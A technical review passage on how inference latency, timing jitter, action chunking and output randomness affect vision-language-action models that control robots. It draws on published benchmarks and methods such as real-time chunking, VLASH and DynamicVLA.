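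A fast inner loop has a similar effect for things that fall. A balance controller with a total delay of 5 milliseconds could in principle keep the peak for a 1-metre pendulum as low as 1.02. Once the controller holds the robot upright, the layer above commands a body that no longer falls by itself, so the exponential bound no longer applies to that layer's delay. Matni and colleagues give the same reason for using a fast bottom layer to control unstable aircraft. This is why Google DeepMind's on-device model can direct a Unitree G1 while replanning only every 1.6 seconds. Its observations are on average at least 0.8 seconds old, and if the model had to balance a 1-metre body alone, the peak would be 12 or more.

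The inner loop, learned or hand-written, needs a direct measurement of the fall, such as from a gyroscope in the torso. It extends the deadline only for what it measures. A push too strong for the feet to absorb forces the robot to take a step, and on stairs or rubble the robot has a few tenths of a second to find a foothold. Miki and colleagues' hiking robot could find one within its walking controller, without waiting for a slower layer.

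## How fast and how regularly large robot models respond

Whether a large model can meet any of these deadlines depends on how long one call takes and how much that time varies. Published figures for VLAs, some measured and some calculated, range from about 3 milliseconds to 18 seconds. Most of this range comes from differences in how the models produce actions, the software that runs them and the chips they run on, and little comes from the number of parameters.

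### One call, stage by stage

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on two computers small enough for a robot to carry, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. Every model received the same camera images, robot state and instruction from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. One model can produce actions in two ways, so the team tested 19 configurations. They switched off all optional speed-ups for this comparison.

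A call begins on the computer's main processor, which resizes the images, splits the instruction into tokens (the units that a language model reads) and copies everything to the graphics processor. A vision network turns each image into more tokens. The language model then reads all the tokens in one pass and stores its intermediate results. The last stage, action generation, turns these results into an action chunk.

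Models differ most in that last stage. π0.5 refines a chunk of random actions as π0.7 does, but in ten passes instead of five. OpenVLA-OFT outputs all its actions in one pass. π0-FAST generates its actions one token at a time, much as a chatbot generates text. DeepThinkVLA generates its reasoning token by token before it produces actions. The table shows how many milliseconds each stage took on the Jetson.

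| Stage | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0-FAST | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and copying the input | 3 | 50 | 6 | 7 |
| Vision encoding | 163 | 44 | 168 | 24 |
| Language-model pass | 69 | 155 | 66 | 53 |
| Action generation | 168 | 2 | 774 | 2,186 |
| Output and other work | 0 | 3 | 1 | 172 |
| Total | 403 | 254 | 1,016 | 2,443 |

π0.5 and π0-FAST take almost the same time to reach the last stage, and then π0-FAST takes more than four times as long to finish. The passes in action generation have to run one after another, so

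$$T_{\text{action}} \approx N\,t$$

where $N$ is the number of passes and $t$ the time for each. On the Jetson, one refining pass took between 4 and 107 milliseconds, depending on the model, and one token took between 20 and 52.

### Why size predicts so little

Across all 19 configurations, the typical call took between 77 milliseconds (X-VLA) and 6.3 seconds (VLA-0) on the Jetson, and between 114 milliseconds and 17.9 seconds on the AMD computer. Parameter count explained 9 per cent of the variation in call time on the Jetson and 15 per cent on the AMD computer. VLA-0 has 3.8 billion parameters and GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion, but VLA-0 was 53 times slower because it writes its actions as 208 tokens of decimal digits.

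Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, found the same effect on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. Diffusion Policy, which has fewer than a billion parameters, needed 378 milliseconds per call because it makes 100 refining passes, while the much larger π0 needed 102 milliseconds.

Larger models are still slower when everything else stays the same. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of scaling up every part of π0, from 2.7 billion parameters to 81 billion. A call on a B100, a data-centre processor, would lengthen from 3.2 milliseconds to 104, roughly in proportion to size. The correlation in VLA-HWBench is weak because released models differ in many other ways and the largest has only 8 billion parameters.

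### Supplying 20 actions a second

The robot in LIBERO executes 20 actions a second, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model's latency, divided by the number of actions in its chunk, was below 50 milliseconds. Ten of the 19 configurations passed on the Jetson and nine on the AMD computer. Every model that generates tokens one by one failed, whether or not it reasons first.

This test measures throughput, not reaction time. π0.5 and another model, NORA-1.5, both took 405 milliseconds per call on the Jetson. π0.5 produced 50 actions in that time, or one every 8 milliseconds, and passed easily. NORA-1.5 produced five, or one every 81 milliseconds, and failed. But if each robot executes its whole chunk before switching to the next, the reaction-time formula given earlier implies that the robot running π0.5 would take 1.7 seconds on average to respond to a sudden event. The robot running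 NORA-1.5 would take about 0.7 seconds, even though it would have to pause between chunks.

### How much faster a call can get

A latency figure means little unless the software setup is also known. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports 314 milliseconds for a π0.5 call on an RTX 4090 with compilation switched off. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* reports 62-millisecond calls on a close variant of the same card.

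Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each improvement on the Jetson, using a lighter version of the π0.5 task with ten actions per chunk. The call initially took 318 milliseconds. Compilation, which bundles thousands of small jobs for the graphics processor into a few large ones, cut this to 128 milliseconds. FlashRT, software written for VLAs, cut it to 73. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 cut it to 44, for a total speedup of 7.2 times. GR00T N1.7's time fell from 119 milliseconds to 46. FlashRT has 4-bit versions of only these two of the 18 models, and only on the Jetson.

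Such changes can alter what the robot does. Two compiled copies of π0.5 sometimes gave the gripper opposite commands for the same image. Xu and colleagues compared the actions before and after each change but did not measure how often the robot completed its task.

Compressing a model does not always make it faster. In *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compressed SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, and ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a low-cost computer. This cut storage by up to 35 per cent, but no compressed version ran faster, because the software expanded the weights again before every calculation.

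In the 44-millisecond version of π0.5, vision encoding takes about 6 milliseconds, the language-model pass takes 15, and the ten refining passes take 19 in total. Each refining pass takes 1.9 milliseconds, and reading its weights from the Jetson's memory takes at least 1.2. Better software can therefore speed up these passes only a little more, and larger gains would require fewer passes or faster memory.

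*Toward Real-Time VLAs* cuts the model's passes per movement from ten to two. The first pass makes a rough version of the movement and the second corrects it. The time per call fell from 62 to 22 milliseconds, but a real robot did slightly worse at folding clothes.

Going down to one pass is harder. Zuo, An and colleagues (2026), in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, found that stopping after one pass made one model's motion 4.6 times as jerky. They retrained the models to start from the robot's most recent actions, with some noise added, instead of from pure noise. Because the next movement usually continues the last one, the network has only a small change to work out. On an A100, an older data-centre processor, π0.5's response time fell from 83 milliseconds to 54, and its success rate on LIBERO rose from 97.1 to 99.0 per cent. The response time of Fast-WAM, which also predicts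 future images, fell from 858 milliseconds to 193. π0.5 gained less because its vision and language stages still take the same time. These tests were in simulation, so they did not measure the wear that jerky motion can cause in a gearbox.

To estimate the benefit of faster hardware, Jiang and colleagues calculated a best-case time for each operation in the model:

$$T_{\text{operation}}=\max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak computing speed}},\ \frac{\text{bytes to read}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

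Adding these times together gives the shortest possible call.

| Processor | Usual location | Memory bandwidth | Best-case π0 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | on the robot | 270 GB/s | 52.6 ms |
| RTX 4090 | desktop computer | 1,008 GB/s | 31.1 ms |
| A100 | data centre | 2,039 GB/s | 16.2 ms |
| H100 | data centre | 3,350 GB/s | 6.2 ms |
| B100 | data centre | 8,000 GB/s | 3.2 ms |

These figures are estimates for perfect software. That is a reasonable assumption for the RTX 4090, on which Zhou and colleagues measured 35 milliseconds for a compiled π0. On the Thor, their compiled version took 163 milliseconds, three times the estimate. Better software would therefore help most on the Thor, which is the robot's own computer and where a short delay matters most.

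### Calls that reason before acting

DeepThinkVLA took 2,396 milliseconds per call on the Jetson when it wrote out its reasoning, and 142 milliseconds when Xu and colleagues made it skip that step. MolmoAct2-Think, which estimates the depth of the scene before acting, took about 4.5 seconds. A slightly faster version took 4.2 seconds, which fell to 1.5 when it reused parts of the previous depth estimate. Xu and colleagues caution that such shortcuts need to be tested separately for task success.

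*Unifying Perception and Action* (2025) compares CoT-VLA, which generates a visual prediction and then acts on it, with VITA, which leaves the prediction implicit. On an RTX 4090, CoT-VLA took 168 to 244 milliseconds and VITA took 61 to 71.

Generating reasoning tokens takes up about 91 per cent of the time for each call in both DeepThinkVLA and MolmoAct2-Think, so faster vision or fewer refining passes would barely shorten it. A robot that reasons for two seconds before each movement needs a separate fast layer to respond when it slips. The case for such a layer is as strong for these models as it was when VLAs first appeared.

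### Jitter and the slowest call

A hard deadline is one that a controller must never miss, so even its slowest response must be fast enough. The average response time is a poor guide to the slowest. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on a PC, SmolVLA took 400 milliseconds on average, but one call in twenty took more than 612 milliseconds.

Models that do the same arithmetic on every call take a fairly consistent time to respond. In VLA-HWBench, 90 per cent of π0.5's calls on the Jetson took between 392 and 426 milliseconds, and its typical latency changed by only 2 per cent across 24 images from one task. Models that generate tokens can need more for some scenes than others. In the same kind of test, latency varied by 38 per cent for π0-FAST and by 122 per cent for the token-generating version of MolmoAct2. Better scheduling cannot remove that variation, because the amount of computation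 changes.

Showing that a model always meets its deadline takes far more calls than most experiments include. Huang and colleagues recorded 395 calls to the uncompressed SmolVLA on the Orin Nano, and all of them finished within one second, the time a robot needs to carry out 20 actions at 20 a second. None of the 423 calls to the most compressed version met that limit. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for dangerous failures, the uncompressed version's true rate of late calls could be as high as one in 130, if the calls are independent. At one call a second, that would be a late response about every two minutes.

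Engineers who run fusion experiments test timing more strictly. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, ran small networks 1,000 times a second on the control computers of DIII-D, an American tokamak, and counted every late cycle. One network, with 160,000 parameters, normally took about a third of a millisecond to run. When four other programs shared its processor core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. With real-time priority, which lets a program interrupt ordinary ones, it missed none, and its slowest response took 0.34 milliseconds. Real-time priority also solved the problem when the network ran on an A100 GPU.

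Reserving a processor core does not always prevent such interference. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that other programs still disturbed a loop on its own core, and that moving the whole loop onto the graphics processor cut the jitter of three image-recognition networks by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.

None of the VLA timings above is a guaranteed maximum. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) makes this point about NVIDIA's published figure for GR00T N1.7, 27.9 milliseconds on an H100 with one camera. A designer would also need limits on how much that time varies and on communication delay.

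Irregular timing also makes motion rougher, even where no deadline exists. In *JitterVLA*, Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026) sent the same targets to a simulated moving mass with different delays. Constant delays of 0, 200 and 400 milliseconds gave almost identical peak jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes). Spreading the delays by 200 milliseconds raised peak jerk by about 17 per cent. The simulated mass was much simpler than a robot arm, so the size of the effect may differ on real hardware.

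### Calls over a network

Jiang and colleagues estimate that a call to π0 on a B100 GPU would take 8 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7, 28 over 5G and 73 over 4G. A call over 4G to a distant data centre would take 273 milliseconds, of which running the model would take about three. In the tests of *vla.cpp* (2026) on a UR10e arm, a real network added about 161 milliseconds to remote calls.

These estimates assume fixed delays, but delays on real networks vary. When *Offload or Overload* (2026) added a delay in each direction with a mean of 10 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15, π0.5's success rate fell from 80 to 70 per cent. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) measured how well a simulated cloud service kept its robots supplied with actions, and found that it performed well with high jitter and typical delays of up to 100 milliseconds. This does not necessarily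 contradict the first result, because a robot with a steady supply of actions can still fail if those actions are based on an old image.

*Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) distinguishes two ways a response can be late. It can arrive after the new actions should have taken over, so the robot continues with its old plan. It can also arrive after the old actions have run out, leaving the robot with nothing to execute.

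### Which loops a large model can now run

The second premise of the argument, that large models respond too late and at irregular intervals, now holds for only some control loops. If a robot uses the version of π0.5 that responds in 44 milliseconds and starts each call as soon as the last one ends, each result stays in use for another 44 milliseconds, which adds 22 milliseconds to the delay on average. With the 65 milliseconds of camera and motor delay measured in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, the total is about 130 milliseconds. That is short enough to balance a 1-metre pendulum, even allowing for slow motors, but too long for a 10-centimetre pendulum or a knocked cup of water.

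This calculation covers only timing and does not show that π0.5 could learn to balance anything. The usual, unoptimized version would be far too slow to try. The remaining delay also matters for ordinary tasks. *VLALagBench* (2026) reports that 100 milliseconds of model latency can nearly halve success on moving targets, though the effect varies widely between tasks and models.

The premise that large models are too slow holds for loops that run 1,000 times a second on any computer that a robot carries today. On the Jetson, one refining pass of π0.5 takes longer than the one-millisecond cycle. Chen and colleagues found that the software in regular use at DIII-D needs 1 to 2 nanoseconds per parameter on one processor core, so a network that runs within a millisecond can have at most a million parameters. Newer compilers allow larger networks, but π0.5 has about four billion parameters.

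Data-centre hardware comes closer to the rates of low-level control. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a B100 GPU with a fast wired connection could run the vision and action parts of π0 about 680 times a second if the language model ran separately at five updates a second. Most of those 680 updates would be wasted, because ordinary cameras take only 24 to 60 pictures a second.

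## Whether planned sequences of actions can replace fast feedback

Action chunks let a slow model supply commands at a high rate. If those commands are good enough, the robot may need little fast feedback, and the argument that foundation models are too slow for low-level control becomes much weaker. Robots that fold shirts and pack lunch-boxes already work this way. It is much less clear whether the method also works when something moves unexpectedly.

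### Twenty-five commands from one call

A model might output 50 target positions per call, spaced 20 milliseconds apart, so that one chunk covers a second of motion. Each call takes 0.1 seconds, and the robot requests a new chunk every 0.5 seconds. The model receives its first image at time zero. When the chunk arrives, the times of the first five targets have passed, so the robot starts with the sixth. At 0.5 seconds the model receives a new image, and the robot keeps following the old chunk until the new one arrives at 0.6 seconds. The robot uses 25 targets from each call and never has to stop.

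Engineers call this asynchronous execution. In synchronous execution, the robot stands still during every call. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the condition for doing without the pauses:

$$d \le s \le H-d$$

Here $H$ is the number of actions in a chunk, $s$ is the number the robot executes per call, and $d$ is the delay of a call, counted in actions. In the example, $5 \le 25 \le 45$. Even a slow model can meet this condition if it plans far enough ahead. *DiffWAM* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone model whose onboard version takes 1.08 seconds per call, but each call plans about five seconds of flight.

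The cost appears when something happens just after the model has received an image.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The model receives an image |
| Just after 0 s | Someone knocks the cup that the robot is reaching for |
| 0.1 s | A new chunk takes over, based on the image from before the knock |
| 0.5 s | The model receives the first image that shows the knock |
| 0.6 s | The first commands that allow for the knock reach the servo |

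*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) gives the worst-case response time as $d+s$ actions. Here that is 30 actions of 20 milliseconds each, or 0.6 seconds, and the average is 0.35 seconds. A cup knocked off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, which is less than the worst-case response time.

Until the new commands arrive, only the servo can respond. If something knocks the cup, the servo has no error to correct because the joints are where the plan put them, so the hand closes where the cup used to be.

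Starting each model call as soon as the last one ends would cut the longest wait in the example from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds. But the robot would then switch chunks ten times a second, and successive chunks may not agree.

### Joining one chunk to the next

In Black, Galliker and Levine's example of the problem, a robot has to get past an obstacle. The old chunk goes over it, and the new chunk, which started from different random noise, goes under. If the robot switches directly to the new chunk when it arrives, it has to jump from one path to the other, with an acceleration far outside anything in its training.

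The oldest remedy is to average. The robot keeps all recent chunks and, for each moment $t$, executes a weighted mean of the commands that they contain for that moment:

$$a_t=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_{t|i}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $a_{t|i}$ is the command from chunk $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. This softens the jump, but the average of a path over the obstacle and a path under it runs into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine's own method, real-time chunking (RTC), makes the new chunk agree with the old one while the model is still generating it. Its inputs are the latest observation, the unused part of the old chunk and a forecast of the delay, for which it takes the longest of the last ten delays. The actions that will run during the call are already settled, so RTC fixes them and has the model fill in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. At each refining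 pass, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one, and corrects the difference with a weight for each action $i$:

$$W_i=\begin{cases}1 & i<d\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d\le i<H-s\\[4pt] 0 & i\ge H-s\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

With π0.5, a chunk has 50 actions, the robot executes about 25 of them, and the delay lasts about six actions. The first six actions of the new chunk must match the old chunk. The next 19 should resemble it less and less closely so that they can still respond to the new image. The last 25 are new.

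The first experiment used 12 tasks involving throwing, catching and balancing in the Kinetix simulator, with 2,048 runs per setting. RTC performed best under delay, while averaging performed poorly even without it. RTC also improved the more often it replanned, so smoother joins between action sequences made it practical to wait less time before replanning.

The second experiment ran π0.5 on two-armed robots in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. It comprised 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. The team added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay to some trials. With synchronous inference, the robots completed less work as the delay grew, while RTC's output did not fall. With averaging, the added delay made the arms shake so badly that it triggered the robots' protective stop.

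The robot lost nothing from an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, but the cable, the shirts and the dishes all stayed where they were until it moved them. The experiment shows that delay need not make motion jerky. It didn't test how the robot would cope with a moving object, so it is weaker evidence against the rate claim than it seems.

RTC's corrections also lengthened the model's computation from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved this work into training. They pick a random delay $d$ for each training example, give the model the first $d$ correct actions without noise, and score it only on the actions that follow. The model learns to continue from the actions the robot is already committed to, so a call needs no extra correction.

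In the Kinetix tasks, this version beat the original at delays of two or more steps and did very slightly worse at shorter ones. The two versions performed about equally on real robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso with the π0.6 model. The total delay was 108 milliseconds for the new version and 135 for the original, and both finished sooner than a synchronous robot. However, the designer has to guess the likely delays before training, and the new version lacks the original's gradual weighting of later actions.

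### Starting from where the arm will be

A joined chunk can still begin from outdated information about the robot's own body. If the arm moves at 30 centimetres a second during a call of 0.1 seconds, it is 3 centimetres from where the model assumes it to be when the new chunk starts. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, correct for this by adding the commands that will run during the call to the measured state:

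$$\hat s_{t+d}=s_t+a_t+a_{t+1}+\dots+a_{t+d-1}$$

This holds when each command is a change in position. When the commands are absolute positions, the last one before the switch serves as the estimate of the arm's future state. The model then receives this estimate along with the current image.

The substitution doesn't work well on an ordinary VLA, because such models tend to rely on the image and make little use of the joint readings. Tang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on examples that pair one image with the arm's state and the correct actions at several slightly later moments. Since the correct actions vary while the image stays the same, the model has to use the arm's state to predict them.

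With a delay of four steps in Kinetix, VLASH succeeded 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent for plain switching. The VLASH figure may somewhat overstate its performance on a real robot, because Tang and colleagues estimated the future state by running the simulator forward. Their estimate could therefore include the effects of collisions, information a real robot would not have.

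Experiments on real hardware compared the longest possible reaction times. If a model call takes $L$ and the robot takes $D$ to execute a chunk of actions, the longest reaction time is $D+2L$ for a synchronous robot and $2L$ for one that calls the model continuously. With π0.5 running on an RTX 5090 desktop graphics card and one camera image, these times are 559 and 59 milliseconds, respectively. Continuous calling accounts for all of this improvement, so a robot that switched chunks without any state estimate would react just as quickly.

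But a robot that reacted quickly evidently still needed VLASH's estimate of the arm's position to react accurately. In a table-tennis test against a human player, π0.5 returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with synchronous execution, plain switching or RTC. In whack-a-mole, where the robot hits targets as they light up, the average scores were 28.8 with VLASH, 11.0 with RTC, 8.6 with plain switching and 3.2 with synchronous execution.

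### Six methods folding the same shirts

Inventors usually test their own methods on tasks that suit them, so it is useful that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* compares six existing methods on the same task. Two arms running π0.5 had to flatten and fold a crumpled T-shirt, 30 times with each method. Legato, the only method in the table not yet described, trains the model to continue smoothly from its previous chunk. The last column gives the peak acceleration of one joint in a representative trial.

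| Method | Shirts folded | Mean time | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legato | 29 of 30 | 74 s | 47 rad/s² |
| VLASH | 28 of 30 | 78 s | 74 rad/s² |
| Averaging | 23 of 30 | 94 s | 26 rad/s² |
| Plain switching | 19 of 30 | 124 s | 744 rad/s² |
| RTC, training-time version | 19 of 30 | 129 s | 393 rad/s² |
| RTC, original | 18 of 30 | 134 s | 66 rad/s² |

RTC made the motion much gentler than plain switching but folded no more shirts, although it called the model three times a second instead of once. Averaging gave the smoothest motion and still came third. Smoother motion evidently does not guarantee success, even when the shirt lies still on the table. Each method ran at the rates that had worked best for it in preliminary trials, so the settings differed. Thirty trials are also too few to rank the bottom four with any confidence, but the gap between VLASH and the original RTC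 is large enough to take seriously.

### Objects that do not wait

Tests with static objects can almost completely hide the disadvantage of long action chunks. In *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026), every controller succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on two simulated tasks. The experimenters then added slowly varying random errors to the robot's commands. As the errors grew, a controller that executed eight actions per call did worst on average, and one that chose a new action at every step held up best.

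*DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test called DOM, in which a simulated arm has to pick up household objects moving at up to a metre a second. Over 1,800 trials each, π0.5 succeeded 11.1 per cent of the time, RTC 11.2 per cent, VLASH 12.3 per cent and the paper's own model, also called DynamicVLA, 47.1 per cent. DynamicVLA has only 0.4 billion parameters and takes 226 milliseconds per call on an older workstation card.

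Some of DynamicVLA's advantage comes from its speed. With a slower vision network that lengthened each call to 523 milliseconds, success fell to 28.9 per cent. Another part comes from skipping outdated actions. Each chunk has 20 actions, to be carried out at 25 a second, and about six are out of date when the chunk arrives. Without skipping, the success rate was 39.7 per cent, because the robot carried out movements meant for where the object had been a quarter of a second earlier.

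Xie and colleagues then added the joining methods to the version without the rule. Averaging and RTC both reduced jerk slightly but left the success rate almost unchanged, at 39.7 and 39.8 per cent respectively. This seems to conflict with the finding by Li, Han and colleagues that smooth joins helped more than low latency on moving objects. The results may differ because DynamicVLA's successive chunks already agreed fairly well, which left little for a joining method to correct.

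The same pattern is clearer on real robots. In *RAVEL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an arm return table-tennis balls and pick cubes off a moving conveyor belt, 20 times per method. RAVEL is also the name of their method. The last column gives the median age of the image each command was based on.

| Method | Balls returned | Cubes picked up | Age of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0% | 0% | 309 ms |
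| RTC | 0% | 0% | 465 ms |
| Plain switching | 5% | 20% | 236 ms |
| VLASH | 25% | 90% | 244 ms |
| RAVEL | 75% | 95% | 118 ms |

VLASH and plain switching used images of almost the same age, yet VLASH picked up 90 per cent of the cubes and plain switching picked up 20 per cent. A cube on a steady belt is predictable, so the robot mostly needs to know where its arm will be. The ball leaves the robot less time, and fresher images seem to have mattered more in that task. RAVEL, RTC, plain switching and synchronous execution all succeeded 40 to 45 per cent of the time at picking up a tennis ball and putting it in a basket.

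### Correcting a chunk while it runs

RAVEL uses fresher images because its action network no longer waits for the large vision-language backbone. It keeps a queue of future actions in which the next one is almost finished and the last is pure noise. At every control step, the action network refines the whole queue once, releases the first action and adds a new noisy one at the end. The backbone runs in the background, and the action network uses its latest results along with their age. A small image encoder also passes the current image directly to the action network.

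Success on DOM fell from 44.9 to 16.7 per cent when Chen, Yu and colleagues ignored the time that the backbone had spent computing. The small encoder raised the overall success rate only from 44.1 to 46.9 per cent, but it raised the rate from 49.0 to 62.5 per cent on the trials that test reactions to objects moving at different speeds.

*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) reports a similar result for a humanoid controller that splits a slow backbone from a fast action network. Running the two separately did slightly worse than having the action network wait for the backbone every time. Training the action network on the outdated backbone results it would receive then added 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

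Sendai and colleagues leave the large model alone and add a small network beneath it. At every control step this network receives the newest observation, the action that the chunk prescribes for that moment, the action's place in the chunk and some of the large model's internal features. It outputs a correction:

$$a^{\text{executed}}_{t+k}=a^{\text{chunk}}_{t+k}+\Delta a_{t+k}$$

The network trains on recorded demonstrations. For each moment in a demonstration, the large model computes a command from an earlier image, and the network learns the difference between that command and what the demonstrator did.

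In Kinetix, the correction network had 0.31 million parameters, and under delay it raised success by up to 35 points over plain switching and 23 over RTC. The simulator gave it the state of the scene as a list of numbers, so it did not have to interpret camera images. For LIBERO's household tasks, a network of 32 million parameters used images from two cameras to correct SmolVLA, which has 450 million parameters.

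| Actions executed per call | Delay in steps | SmolVLA alone | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| 40 | 10 | 64.4% | 84.2% |

The gain was largest where the images were oldest. But the network also added 7.4 points with short chunks and no delay, so part of the benefit may come from having a second network fix the first one's errors. LIBERO's objects don't move by themselves, and these tests were all in simulation.

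Even in a static task, the robot's own mistakes produce small surprises. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a simulated robot that screws a leg into a table top. When the robot executed long chunks of actions, it often missed the socket, or the table top slid away while the leg was turning. With short chunks it could aim again, and these failures became very rare.

*VLA-Corrector* (2026) uses a small network to detect when the scene is drifting from the conditions the chunk was planned for. If the drift persists, the network cancels the rest of the chunk and calls the large model for a new one. In the example at the start of the section, this would replace a wait of up to 0.6 seconds with the detection time plus 0.1 seconds.

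### Events after the last image

Asynchronous execution and smooth joins between planned sequences remove the pauses and jerks that would normally show an observer that a model is slow. The arm keeps moving fluidly even when its plan no longer fits the scene, so a person standing next to the robot could easily expect it to react to them sooner than it will.

Chen, Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of old images by pausing the DOM simulator during each call, so that computing time had no effect, and giving the backbone older images. They also gave the model the images' age. When that age rose from two control steps (80 milliseconds) to eight (320 milliseconds), success fell from 46.9 to 31.1 per cent. On LIBERO, where nothing moves by itself, the same method's success rate stayed between 95 and 97 per cent with images up to 15 steps old.

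Xie and colleagues found that their own model, DynamicVLA, tolerated more delay. Adding delay to its usual six steps did no harm as long as each chunk was at least twice as long as the total delay, so a 20-action chunk allows a total delay of up to ten steps. But even without added delay, DynamicVLA was working with images about a quarter of a second old, so it may already have lost any benefit from fresher ones.

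How much an old image matters depends on whether the motion since then was predictable. A model can learn to aim ahead of a ball in flight or a cube on a belt. It cannot aim ahead of a knock that has not happened yet. If a knock changes an object's speed by $\Delta v$, the plan's error when the response begins is

$$\text{error}=\Delta v\times\text{waiting time}$$

A change of 10 centimetres a second amounts to 6 centimetres after 0.6 seconds and 2 centimetres after 0.2 seconds. VLASH has the same limitation for the arm itself, because its estimate assumes that nothing will push the arm during the call.

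There is little evidence on real physical disturbances. Of DOM's nine categories, DynamicVLA did worst on trials with pushes, collisions and sensor noise, scoring 26.5 per cent. Xie and colleagues left pushes out of their real-robot tests because they could not repeat them reliably for each method. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) includes pushes on a simulated arm and blocks that slip from the gripper. It also found that, contrary to expectation, changes to the camera, lighting or textures lowered the scores of ten policies by 5.4 points less on average when introduced mid-motion than when present from the start. A test of reactions therefore has to move something physical, since a new camera angle does not move the objects the robot is handling.

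A robot can detect a knock only from a measurement taken after it happens, and something has to turn that measurement into a command before the next chunk of planned actions arrives. The servo does this for the joints. For the cup, the best methods so far run a small network at every control step, beneath a large model that plans more slowly. Chunks let a large model direct a fast robot, but engineers who rely on them have added a fast feedback loop for tasks with surprises.

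## What randomness in a model's output does to a control loop

Even when action chunks arrive in time, a model may produce different chunks from the same image. Engineers call this behaviour stochastic and often cite it as a reason to keep large models out of low-level motor control. The term covers several behaviours that have different remedies, and some of them do a robot little harm. The harm depends largely on whether an error fades or grows over later steps.

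### Four sources of variation

Sampling noise is there by design. A diffusion model starts each chunk from fresh random numbers, as does a flow-matching model such as π0.5, and a model that generates tokens may draw each one at random from a list of probabilities. *Retriever* (2026) treats such a policy as an ordinary function with one extra input:

$$a_k=f(z_k,\epsilon_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the action, $z_k$ is the information the policy acts on, and $\epsilon_k$ represents the random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. An engineer can replay the same choice by fixing the seed or recording the random numbers.

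Numerical differences can remain even then. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the large numbers are cancelled first. On a graphics processor, the order depends partly on how many requests it is handling together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a language model can therefore answer the same prompt differently alone and in a batch, even when it always picks the most probable token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest cause of such differences, and describes software that removes them by adding in the same order every time. Changing the type or number of processors can also alter the output, although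 *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit precision nearly eliminated the effect. A robot avoids the batch problem if it runs its own model one call at a time, but may not if it shares a server with others.

Rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a close decision, such as whether to shut the gripper. They can also grow when a model works from its own earlier output. *Action Forcing* (2026) describes a video generator that ran with the same weights and seeds on different graphics processors. The first segments were nearly identical, but by the eighth the difference was 30 times as large.

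Plan switching occurs when a task has several good solutions, and methods such as real-time chunking try to prevent it. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a robot that learns from both may change sides between chunks. Fixing the random seed does not rule this out, because a slight change in the image can change which side is chosen.

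The last source is error on unfamiliar input. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Back to Move Forward*, tested π0.5 on altered versions of simulated household tasks. It succeeded 84.9 per cent of the time when the objects were in new places, but only 41.8 per cent when the camera was moved. Fixing the seed makes such an error repeatable but doesn't remove it, so a model that reaches three centimetres to the left of a cup and knocks it over will do so every time.

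| Source | Effect of fixing the seed | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | removes it | none needed |
| Numerical differences | none | fixed order of addition, higher precision |
| Plan switching | may reduce it | make each chunk continue the last |
| Error on unfamiliar input | makes the error repeat | better data, or an independent check |

These sources of randomness are hard to separate in a test. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small VLA completed 136 of 210 simulated episodes on one type of graphics processor and 121 on another. Changing only the number of simulations running in parallel left the total at 136 but changed the outcomes of 56 episodes. The policy was also sampling at random, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from numerical differences.

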